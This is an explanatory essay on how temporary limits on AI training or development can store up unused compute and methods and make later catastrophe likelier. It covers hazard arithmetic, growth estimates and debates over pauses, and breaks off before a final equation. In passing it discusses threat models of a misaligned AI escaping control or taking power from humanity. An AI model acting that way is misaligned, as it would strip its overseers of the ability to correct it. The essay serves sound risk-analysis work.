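# When Blocking an Early AI Risk Makes a Later One Worse

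## How blocking one AI risk can raise a later one

A measure that prevents one kind of AI catastrophe can make a later one more likely or more severe. This side effect is called displacement. It matters most for measures that temporarily hold back AI development or add safeguards to a finished model, because the chips, methods and abilities behind the danger may still be there afterwards.

Suppose governments agree that for two years nobody may train a model with more compute than the largest existing model took. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Compute is the computing work that goes into training, studying and running AI models, together with the chips that do it. Suppose also that the limit prevents a disaster, because without it some developer would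 have trained a model in the first year that it could not control. But companies keep buying chips to serve their customers, and by the time the limit expires the world has far more of them than when it began. A developer that used to advance in modest steps can now go well past the old limit in a single training run.

The difference in chips could be large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, put the total sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. The world's stock had tripled during that year, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. If sales then stayed flat for two years, the total would more than double. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, however, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year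 since 2024, and two more years of that growth would make the total nearly seven times as large. A limit on training would presumably reduce demand for chips, so the figure for a case like this one probably lies between the two.

### Routes, blocking and displacement

A route is one causal path by which AI could lead to catastrophe. For example, a terrorist could use a model to design a pathogen, or a model could escape its developer's control. Blocking a route means reducing the probability that it ends in catastrophe, either partly or to zero.

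The idea that reducing one risk can raise another is older than the debate about AI. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, called the danger that regulators set out to reduce the "target risk" and a danger that their measure increases a "countervailing risk." Airbags were one of his examples. By the US government's count at the time, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both saved more people than they killed, by very different margins. Wiener thought three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, so he did not think that discovering a countervailing risk showed that a measure was a mistake. He also insisted on counting only the increase in risk. Workers who strip asbestos from buildings can get hurt, but they would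 have run some risk in any other job, so only the difference counts against the cleanup. Likewise, when blocking an early AI risk raises a later one, only the increase counts against the measure.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe such a case involving AGI, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might try to take power from humanity, and alignment research is meant to prevent this. But a would-be dictator can only use an AGI that follows instructions, so aligning an AGI removes an obstacle to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They also think that some approaches to alignment could, in principle,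 avoid increasing that risk, and that the size of the tradeoff between the two dangers depends on the technique and on the society that uses it.

### Two effects that resemble displacement

Suppose 1,000 worlds face two dangers in turn. The first destroys 100 of them, and the second destroys one in five of the remaining 900, or 180. If the first danger is blocked completely, all 1,000 worlds reach the second, which destroys 200. That is 20 more than before, but only because more worlds reach the second danger, which still destroys one in five. Similarly, a drug that prevents heart attacks leaves more people alive to die of cancer without causing any cancer. This is survival into an unchanged danger, and it is not an argument against the drug or the block. Displacement would mean that blocking the first danger made the second more deadly, so that it destroyed, for example, one in four of the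 worlds that reached it.

Delay can also be confused with displacement. If a training limit moves an accident from the first year to the third, and the accident is just as likely and just as bad then, the limit has displaced nothing. The only safety it adds is whatever people achieve in the extra two years. A critic may fairly call such a limit useless, but to call it harmful, the critic has to show displacement, meaning that the delay made matters worse, for instance because the third-year accident involves a much stronger model.

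### The arithmetic of two routes

Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first route ends in catastrophe, and *p*₂ the probability that the second does, given that the world has survived the first. The chance of surviving both is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

The formula holds whether or not the two dangers share causes, because *p*₂ is conditional on surviving the first. A block changes one or both probabilities, and it is worthwhile if it raises their product.

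Take *p*₁ = 10% and *p*₂ = 20%, as in the thousand worlds. Survival is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If a measure removes the first route entirely, survival depends on the second alone, and it stays above 72% as long as the second route's probability stays below 28%. That is the break-even point. The second danger can grow by up to eight percentage points, two fifths of its original size, before the measure does more harm than good. The margin is eight points and not ten because a fifth of the worlds saved from the first danger would have perished in the second anyway. In general the margin is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), and it varies a great deal with the starting values:

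| First route | Second route | Survival with no block | Break-even for the second route | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 72% | 28% | 8 points |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| 1% | 20% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 80% | 18% | 82% | 2 points |

Blocking a grave early danger can thus be worthwhile even if it displaces a lot of risk to a later one, while blocking a one-percent danger is worthwhile only if it displaces almost none. A partial block also leaves less room for displacement. If the measure only halves the risk from the first route, from 10% to 5%, the gain is gone once the risk from the second rises to about 24%.

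So far, every catastrophe has counted the same. That is reasonable if both would cause extinction, because the later one could not then become more severe. Otherwise, each probability has to be multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose either catastrophe would kill a billion people, and the first would also end AI development, which would prevent the second. With a 10% chance of the first, and a 20% chance of the second if the first does not happen, expected deaths are 100 million from the first and 180 million from the second, or 280 million in total. Removing the first risk while leaving the second at 20% reduces expected deaths to 200 million. The total would return to 280 million if the later catastrophe, still at 20%, would kill 1.4 billion people instead.

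Small early disasters are a harder case. Suppose the first catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people. AI development would continue afterward, so the chance of a second catastrophe that kills 1 billion is 20% either way. Expected deaths are 10 million from the first and 200 million from the second. Blocking the first prevents 10 million expected deaths, but raising the chance of the second from 20% to 21% would cancel that benefit. This assumes people would learn nothing from the first disaster. If they would learn from it, an even smaller rise would cancel the benefit.

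### Hazard

Two fixed probabilities are too coarse to describe a measure that mainly affects timing. Hazard is more useful here. It is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, about 11%, because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. In general, a cumulative hazard *H* corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*) and a survival probability of e^(−*H*).

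Because survival chances multiply, cumulative hazards add. A 10% danger is a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, and a 20% danger is one of about 0.223. Their sum, 0.328, corresponds to the 72% survival in the earlier example. This simplifies the break-even rule. A block raises the overall chance of survival if it removes more hazard from the early route than it adds to the later one.

Hazard comes from two sources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called state risk and step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up over time. The EA Forum's topic guide entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as the standard example of a state risk. An impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger, untested model, and it adds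 up with the capability gained, however long the move takes.

State hazard and step hazard respond differently to a slowdown. In Gan's analysis, a developer that spreads the same progress over more months adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues because existing models stay in use. Suppose, for illustration, that the current model carries a state hazard of 0.002 a month and the move to its successor carries a step hazard of 0.10. If the developer makes the move after one month, the total hazard is 0.102, or a 9.7% chance of catastrophe. If it waits 24 months and does no safety work in that time, the total is 0.148, or 13.8%. Waiting lowers the total risk only if safety work during those two years brings the step hazard below 0.054. Gan treats safety work as a stock of knowledge that scales down both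 kinds of hazard, and notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The same reasoning applies to the two-year training limit. If step hazard depends only on how far capability moves, one large jump after the limit is no worse in itself than ten smaller steps covering the same distance. Anyone who fears the jump more must assume that something protective, such as testing or repair, happens between the smaller steps, and that a jump leaves no time for it.

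State hazard is hardest to end for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because developers cannot recall the copies. According to a summary by the policy institute IISD, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse of such models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

Once a risky technology exists, then, standing still carries its own risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude from an economic model that risk is typically lowest when technology grows at some rate above zero. One reason, given in a version they circulated a year earlier, is that faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. They made an exception for cases where acceleration itself contributes directly to the danger. Their argument is about technology as a whole, and a jump to an untested AI model may fall under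 the exception.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligent AI built at that time would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, delay reduces overall existential risk as long as all other existential risks grow by less than a point a year. Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who works at Anthropic, puts the background risk from sources other than AI at roughly a tenth of a point a year, and concludes that several years of delay would be worthwhile if everyone observed the restraint and it could start and stop rationally. He adds that the case for delay depends on how fast AI risk falls during the delay, compared with the risk people run while they wait, rather than on how high AI risk is.

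Together, the two estimates imply that a two-year delay lowers AI risk by two percentage points and raises other risks by 0.2 points, a net reduction of about 1.8 points. Both estimates are guesses, but they give a sense of scale. Faster safety research would make the net reduction larger. A displacement of two points, which is small compared with the 50% McAleese started from, would turn the net reduction into an increase.

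### Four mechanisms

Displacement could happen in four main ways. During a restriction, unused compute and better methods can accumulate and produce an overhang, a gap between the AI that developers could build and the AI they have built. Development can shift to less careful actors whom the restriction does not cover, and the part of the restriction's effect that they undo is called leakage. Safeguards against misuse can leave a latent capability in the model, an ability that remains but that users cannot currently reach. Finally, a measure that prevents small early disasters also removes the warnings they would have provided.

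## How a restriction builds up unused compute and methods

An overhang is a stock of unused compute and methods. It grows while the inputs to AI improve faster than developers are allowed to use them, and it shrinks as developers build models that use them. *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, proposes measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If the rules permit a training run of a certain size and the leading developers could manage one 100 times as large, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

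A restriction need not produce an overhang. Suppose a leading developer stops enlarging its training runs for a year. When it resumes, it might jump straight to the capability it would have reached anyway, which would mean a full year of progress had accumulated during the pause. Or it might continue at its old pace and stay a year behind, which would mean nothing had accumulated. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between these extremes but does not know where.

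### Two meanings of "overhang"

The word "overhang" originally described a situation that involved no restriction. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined that chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove extremely hard to find. When someone finds them, a "computing overhang" of cheap hardware is already available to run the AI. Copies of it could soon outnumber people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term the same way, as a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time the software does, so that when one such system arrives, many probably will.

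In the later sense, developers know how to build a stronger model and own enough chips to do it, but a rule stops them. The spare chips matter mainly because they could train a bigger model, whereas in the original sense they mattered because they could run many copies of a new one.

A limit on training can create both kinds of surplus. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts analysis estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips, while running it takes about eight. The reader also notes that tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine, but the compute needed to run it only by three. If the number of chips grows 16-fold during a training limit, developers can run 16 times as many copies of their existing models without breaking any rule, and they can train something much larger once the limit ends.

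### What keeps growing

Capability depends on chips, methods, data, money and skilled people, and different restrictions stop different ones. In the table, a cap on training runs limits the size of any single run, and a cap on hardware limits the number of chips in use. A ban on research forbids work on better methods but leaves existing models on sale. A full halt stops training, research and the production of new AI chips. The table's entries are deductions from how each rule would work, not measurements.

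| Input | Cap on training runs | Cap on hardware | Ban on research | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Keep growing | Fixed | Keep growing | Fixed or shrinking |
| Methods | Keep improving | Improve more slowly | Nearly stop | Nearly stop |
| Data | Keep growing | Keep growing | Keep growing | Grow slowly |
| Money | Keeps growing | Grows, but cannot buy more chips | Grows while existing models sell | Moves elsewhere |
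| Skilled people | Stay, without practice on larger models | Stay | Leave or lose practice | Leave or lose practice |

A cap on training runs builds up the most unused resources, because it restricts only the last step of development. Developers still need chips to serve customers, who still pay them and generate data by talking to chatbots. Under a hardware cap, developers accumulate money and some new methods, but once the cap ends they have to wait for factories to make more chips. Under a research ban, chips accumulate but methods do not, although researchers would have far more hardware for experiments when the ban ended. AI Impacts adds that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, create no overhang because they hold back the inputs.

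Proposals can also fall between these types. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share drops from 64% to 19% and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Chips would keep accumulating under such a rule, but fewer would be available for discovering methods. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year.

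### A two-year training cap in numbers

To estimate what would accumulate under the two-year limit on the size of training runs, start with chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's grows about threefold a year. If a leading developer's compute quadruples each year, it doubles every six months, and after two years it has doubled four times:

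2⁴ = 16.

Better methods multiply the value of those chips. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less compute, and a central estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. A method that needs a sixth of the compute is worth as much as six times the chips, so two years of such progress are worth a factor of 6², or 36. Together,

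16 × 36 = 576,

or about 2.8 orders of magnitude. The first unrestricted training run could be equivalent to one 576 times as large as the biggest run before the cap, carried out with the old methods.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If methods improve at half the logarithmic rate, they advance by √6, or about 2.45-fold, a year. Over two years they improve sixfold instead of 36-fold, and the total falls to 96. Using the world's stock of chips instead of one developer's compute also lowers the total. By the Epoch AI figures given earlier, that stock would grow between about 2.3-fold and sevenfold in two years.

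| Growth of compute over two years | Growth from methods over two years | Combined | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 36-fold | 576-fold | 2.8 |
| 16-fold | 6-fold | 96-fold | 2.0 |
| 7-fold | 36-fold | about 250-fold | 2.4 |
| 2.3-fold | 6-fold | about 14-fold | 1.1 |

### How fast methods improve

To put a number on algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues first placed AI models on a common scale. They took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI, and gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

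*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the gain in capability from extra compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. Models of different sizes within one family share their methods, so comparing them isolates *k*. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, which improves capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6.

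The uncertainty is large. The three Llama families gave values of *k* between 0.12 and 0.20, and the yearly gain in efficiency could be anywhere from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a second estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. The researchers inferred that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold, from the growth of time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. At 3.5-fold a year, the two-year example would come to about 196-fold. The slower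 scenario of 2.45-fold a year is below both central estimates but within both ranges.

Developers' own data also indicate that methods play a large role. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Even so, Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

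Much of the progress came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, predict text almost equally well after pretraining, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Only part of this gain came from better methods, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

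### Progress that a training cap does not store

Some of the 576-fold growth would already have been used when the cap ended, because a cap on training compute does not stop developers from using better methods in runs of the permitted size. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and that better methods would raise it by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant. (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.56 units apart.) Models would therefore still gain about 0.6 units over two years under the cap.

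The unused buildup is mainly the 16-fold growth in compute. With *k* at 0.168, that growth is worth about 0.47 units, or roughly ten months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. With *k* between 0.12 and 0.20, it would be worth seven to twelve months. If the rule had instead forbidden any model more capable than the best existing one, the methods would have gone unused too. The combined 576-fold gain would have been worth about 1.07 units, or nearly two years of progress.

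The division is less clear if some methods work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a technique that saves a tenth of the compute in a small run might be worth a factor of four in a run 100,000 times as large. Estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when training runs were growing, so they count some gains that needed the extra compute as gains from methods alone. In another invented example, a threefold gain shrinks to 2.5-fold when the old and new methods are compared at the same compute. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare methods every few months, before compute has grown much. It could be larger during a two-year cap. Capability would then rise more slowly under the cap than the estimates suggest, and some of the benefit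 of new methods would appear only in the first large run afterward.

### Why the build-up would probably be smaller

The 576-fold figure assumes that compute and methods keep growing as they would have without the restriction. But a training cap would remove one reason to buy chips, and investors who expected stronger models might put in less money. AI Impacts lists several feedback loops: capable models bring in revenue, attract investment and talented staff, generate useful data and speed up research. Holding back the models weakens all of these, which makes it harder for a developer to catch up to where it would otherwise have been.

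Developers would also have fewer reasons to run experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says developers use experiments to get their methods right before committing to a long and costly training run. If the law forbids the large run, some of those experiments lose their purpose. Engineers could move to research that is useful under the cap, but AI Impacts doubts that people who specialize in enlarging training runs can easily switch to inventing algorithms.

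Some skills come only from building large models. AI Impacts says a developer would do better on a 10²⁸ FLOP training run if it had completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, although nobody knows how much better. Resources alone do not guarantee a better model. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had. A developer with 16 times the compute after a two-year cap might also waste some of it.

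All of this would reduce the build-up, but AI's own contribution to research could increase it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from a METR investigation of Anthropic that the company has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Under a training cap, existing models could still do research, and the growing number of chips could run more of them. Methods might then improve faster than sixfold a year, so 576 is an upper bound only if research does not speed up.

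### Research under a compute limit

How much a restriction slows the discovery of methods depends on how much compute researchers need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the compute used to train every model for it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still required many chips at once. Testing ZeRO,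 which spreads training over many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict compute limit. Capping researchers' total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Both caps are far stricter than the two-year rule, under which nearly all research of this kind could presumably continue.

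Innovations are requiring more compute and hardware, however. Excluding those that needed almost no operations, Barnett found that the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research. That level would still be 10 to 100 times below what was used to train frontier models in 2025.

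Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at large scale, so developing these innovations took more compute than Barnett's totals show. Barnett also had no data on innovations that companies keep secret, and excluded reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. However, researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully than researchers who had plenty. The count also treats all innovations as equal, but a strict cap would matter less if the half that survives it provided most of the gains than if that half provided few of them.

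Whitfill and colleagues reach a more optimistic view of what limits on compute can do, but they build the result partly into their assumptions. In their model, a multiplier *A* stands for the quality of methods, and it improves according to

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the compute spent on experiments, *λ* measures how much experiments help, and *β* how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the long run, *A* then grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate at which experimental compute grows. They also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute. Combined with the steady growth of compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025, this implies that halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

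OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow after about 2028. Under the model, this slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability on those tasks, the delay would be seven years.

To check part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute similarly in both, and a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation. This supports the assumed link between training compute and time horizon, but it does not test whether discovering methods depends on experimental compute. The main model also does not allow researchers, human or artificial, to make up for a shortage of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons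 by about 45% instead of 50%.

Under the parameters of that extended version, if the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, methods improve about 1.35-fold a year in the long run when experimental compute stays fixed, and about 2.1-fold when it quadruples every year. By this rough estimate, a hardware cap would slow the accumulation of methods considerably, while a cap on training runs would barely affect it.

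Barnett's data are compatible with this model, because the experiment that establishes a method can take little compute even when finding the method took hundreds of failed attempts, which Barnett could not count. The disagreement matters mostly for hardware caps and limits on research compute. Under a cap on training runs, experimental compute keeps growing, so methods keep improving on either view.

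### Limits written in units of compute

As methods improve, developers can train more capable models within the same compute limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the European Commission can amend that threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

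Suppose a model now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If methods improve sixfold a year, an equally capable model will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now and 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years from now. A regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would have to lower the limit just as fast, without knowing whether the true rate was twofold or twentyfold.

Lowering the limit to hold capability constant leaves a larger overhang than keeping the limit fixed. Unused compute builds up in both cases, but a falling limit also causes unused improvements in methods to build up, which under a fixed limit would have gone into making the permitted models better. In the two-year example, the overhang at the end is 16-fold with a fixed limit and 576-fold with a falling one. A regulator therefore has to choose between more capable models during the restriction and a larger overhang after it.

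Enforcement also gets harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, because smaller groups of chips are harder to find and monitor. After Anthropic disclosed its training figures, the pseudonymous forum writer backslashN argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new methods public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its 2026 models but not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guessed that the strongest Claude model might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so matching it with methods three times as efficient would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

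A limit could instead use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, developers would cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Unlike a limit in FLOP, a loss limit accounts for better pretraining methods, because these lower the loss even when compute stays the same. But it misses improvements from reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 predicts text better, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

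## What happens when the restriction ends

When a restriction ends, progress could resume at its old rate or catch up to the trend it would have followed without the restriction. If it resumes at its old rate, every later model is delayed by the length of the restriction, and developers spend as much time at each level of capability as they would have anyway. If it catches up, developers move faster, so the delay shrinks or disappears, but they have less time with each new model before the next one arrives. A later loss of control could then become more likely than if nobody had imposed the restriction.

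How much faster developers move depends on how soon they catch up. Suppose a restriction stops all progress for two years. To be back on trend six months after it ends, developers would have to make two and a half years of progress in those six months, five times the usual pace. If they took two years to catch up, they would need only twice the usual pace. A two-year cap on training runs would leave only about ten months of progress to make up, by the earlier estimate. To catch up within six months, developers would have to make 16 months of progress in that time, a little under three times the usual pace.

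### Sudden progress and the feedback loop

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that such a burst would do more harm than the pause did good. Belrose reasons that alignment researchers must repeatedly observe how a model behaves, then choose and apply a correction, because nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt. While progress is gradual, each model is only modestly more capable than the last, so researchers can use well-tested older models to help correct the new one. After a sudden jump, the new model may be more capable than the researchers and all the AI systems they trust combined. If it has the wrong aims, they may get no chance to fix it.

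Belrose attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to jumps of this kind, and considers even moderately abrupt progress much riskier than smooth progress. On that view, a pause can lose more safety when it ends than it gained while it lasted. The essay's estimate of the build-up is lower than the figures in the previous section because it counts only cheaper chips. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

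Belrose also thinks researchers would gain little from the extra time during a pause, because they could test their ideas only on existing models, the strongest of which was then GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, and Belrose thinks their mostly theoretical work achieved very little and may have spread false ideas. In Belrose's view, a pause would bring back those conditions. That comparison has weakened since 2023, because researchers under a restriction today would still have models that can do a good deal of AI research themselves.

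*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum essay from August 2023, replies that a pause could be less useful than it looks without being harmful. The overhang would make it harmful only if both most progress on alignment must come from studying close-to-superhuman models and the rebound is so fast that, by the time AI reaches a given capability, researchers have learned less than they would have without the pause. The essay leaves the first claim open and disputes the second.

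It compares two paths. On the first, capability rises by one point at each of ten steps. On the second, it stays at zero through the ninth step and gains all ten points at the tenth. The first path gives researchers more time with strong models, but it is safer only if three conditions hold. Danger has to begin near ten points, because if it began at two or seven, much of the first path would involve dangerous models. On the second path, all ten points have to actually arrive at once. What researchers learn from safe models also has to hold for dangerous ones.

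People who stress the value of working with strong models often expect most alignment work to happen in a short period before superintelligence, perhaps two years long. A rebound would take much of that period from researchers only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues, as its main objection, that this would be difficult because a pause reduces demand for everything that drives progress: chips, better methods, the tools for large training runs and the skilled people who use them. Many of the missing steps also have to happen one after another. Regardless of the rebound, a pause would also help if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived while it was in force.

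A reader responded to the essay by calculating that, over a three-year pause, better chips would multiply the compute a given budget buys by 64, and better methods would contribute another factor of 64. If developers also doubled their budgets every year, the first training run after the pause would effectively be about 32,000 times as large. The essay's author replied that chipmakers plan around expected demand, so they would invest less if their largest customers had to stop. The reader answered that Nvidia also makes graphics cards for gaming, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising during a pause.

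The figure of 32,000 is less alarming than it seems, because under the previous section's relation between compute and capability it corresponds to about 1.75 units, or a little over three years of progress at the recent pace. The reader's calculation therefore describes a full return to trend after a three-year pause, not a leap beyond it, though three years of progress would still arrive in one training run.

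Much of this disagreement depends on what the restriction stops. One reader thought the essay was right about a thorough halt to AI research, but that a cap on the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. This fits the earlier comparison, in which a full halt held back both chips and methods and a cap on training runs held back neither. The reply is therefore strongest for thorough halts, which governments would find hardest to agree on.

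### Whether spending is still rising

Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, adds the condition of whether transformative AI arrives during a "ramp-up" of spending on training or after it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. During the ramp-up, training runs grow because developers are willing to pay more for them and because each dollar buys more compute. The ramp-up ends when the leading developer is spending as much as it ever will on a single run. After that, runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper.

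If transformative AI arrives after the ramp-up, training larger models now would make later progress smoother. Developers who have been training the largest models they can afford have no spare money for a sudden jump, so progress can go only as fast as chips improve. If an earlier restriction had kept their spending far below what they could afford, they could raise it all at once when the restriction ended.

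If transformative AI arrives during the ramp-up, developers can make a sudden jump by spending more, whether or not there was ever a restriction. In that case, larger training runs now bring transformative AI closer without making its arrival much more gradual. Gloor concludes that an opponent of limits must either be confident that transformative AI is far off or accept a probable disaster if it comes soon in exchange for better odds if it comes late. Gloor rejects the second option because slowing down too late cannot be undone, whereas slowing down too early may turn out to be harmless.

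Spending was still climbing steeply in 2026, and OpenAI's projections imply a slowdown only after about 2028. By Gloor's test, the overhang argument is therefore weak if transformative AI arrives in the next couple of years and stronger if it arrives in the 2030s. But the test accounts only for limits on money. Even a developer with unlimited funds cannot train on chips that factories haven't made yet, and a pause gives factories time to make more. So even a restriction imposed while spending is still climbing can allow faster progress afterward than extra spending alone could have produced.

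### A pause in which safety research achieves nothing

Gan's economic model quantifies this for the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. A variable *F* measures capability and rises from 0 to 1 over this period. With no restriction, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

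To see what a pause does by itself, Gan considers the case in which safety research produces no protection at all. The hazard in any month is then

*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed.

The first term is the state hazard of a model of capability *F*. The second is the step hazard, where *k*(*F*) is the danger per unit of capability gained and speed is the capability gained per month. Making a given capability gain faster doesn't change the total step hazard, but it lowers the total state hazard because the developer spends less time at each level.

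In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to research, and compute doubles every six months even during a pause. A developer that stops for a year therefore returns with four times the compute and does research twice as fast at the same level of capability. Its research then speeds up further as its AI models get better at AI research.

The pause thus has two effects. While it lasts, the current model stays in use and adds state hazard. After it ends, the developer crosses every remaining level faster than it would have at full speed, which saves state hazard. The change in cumulative hazard is the difference between the two:

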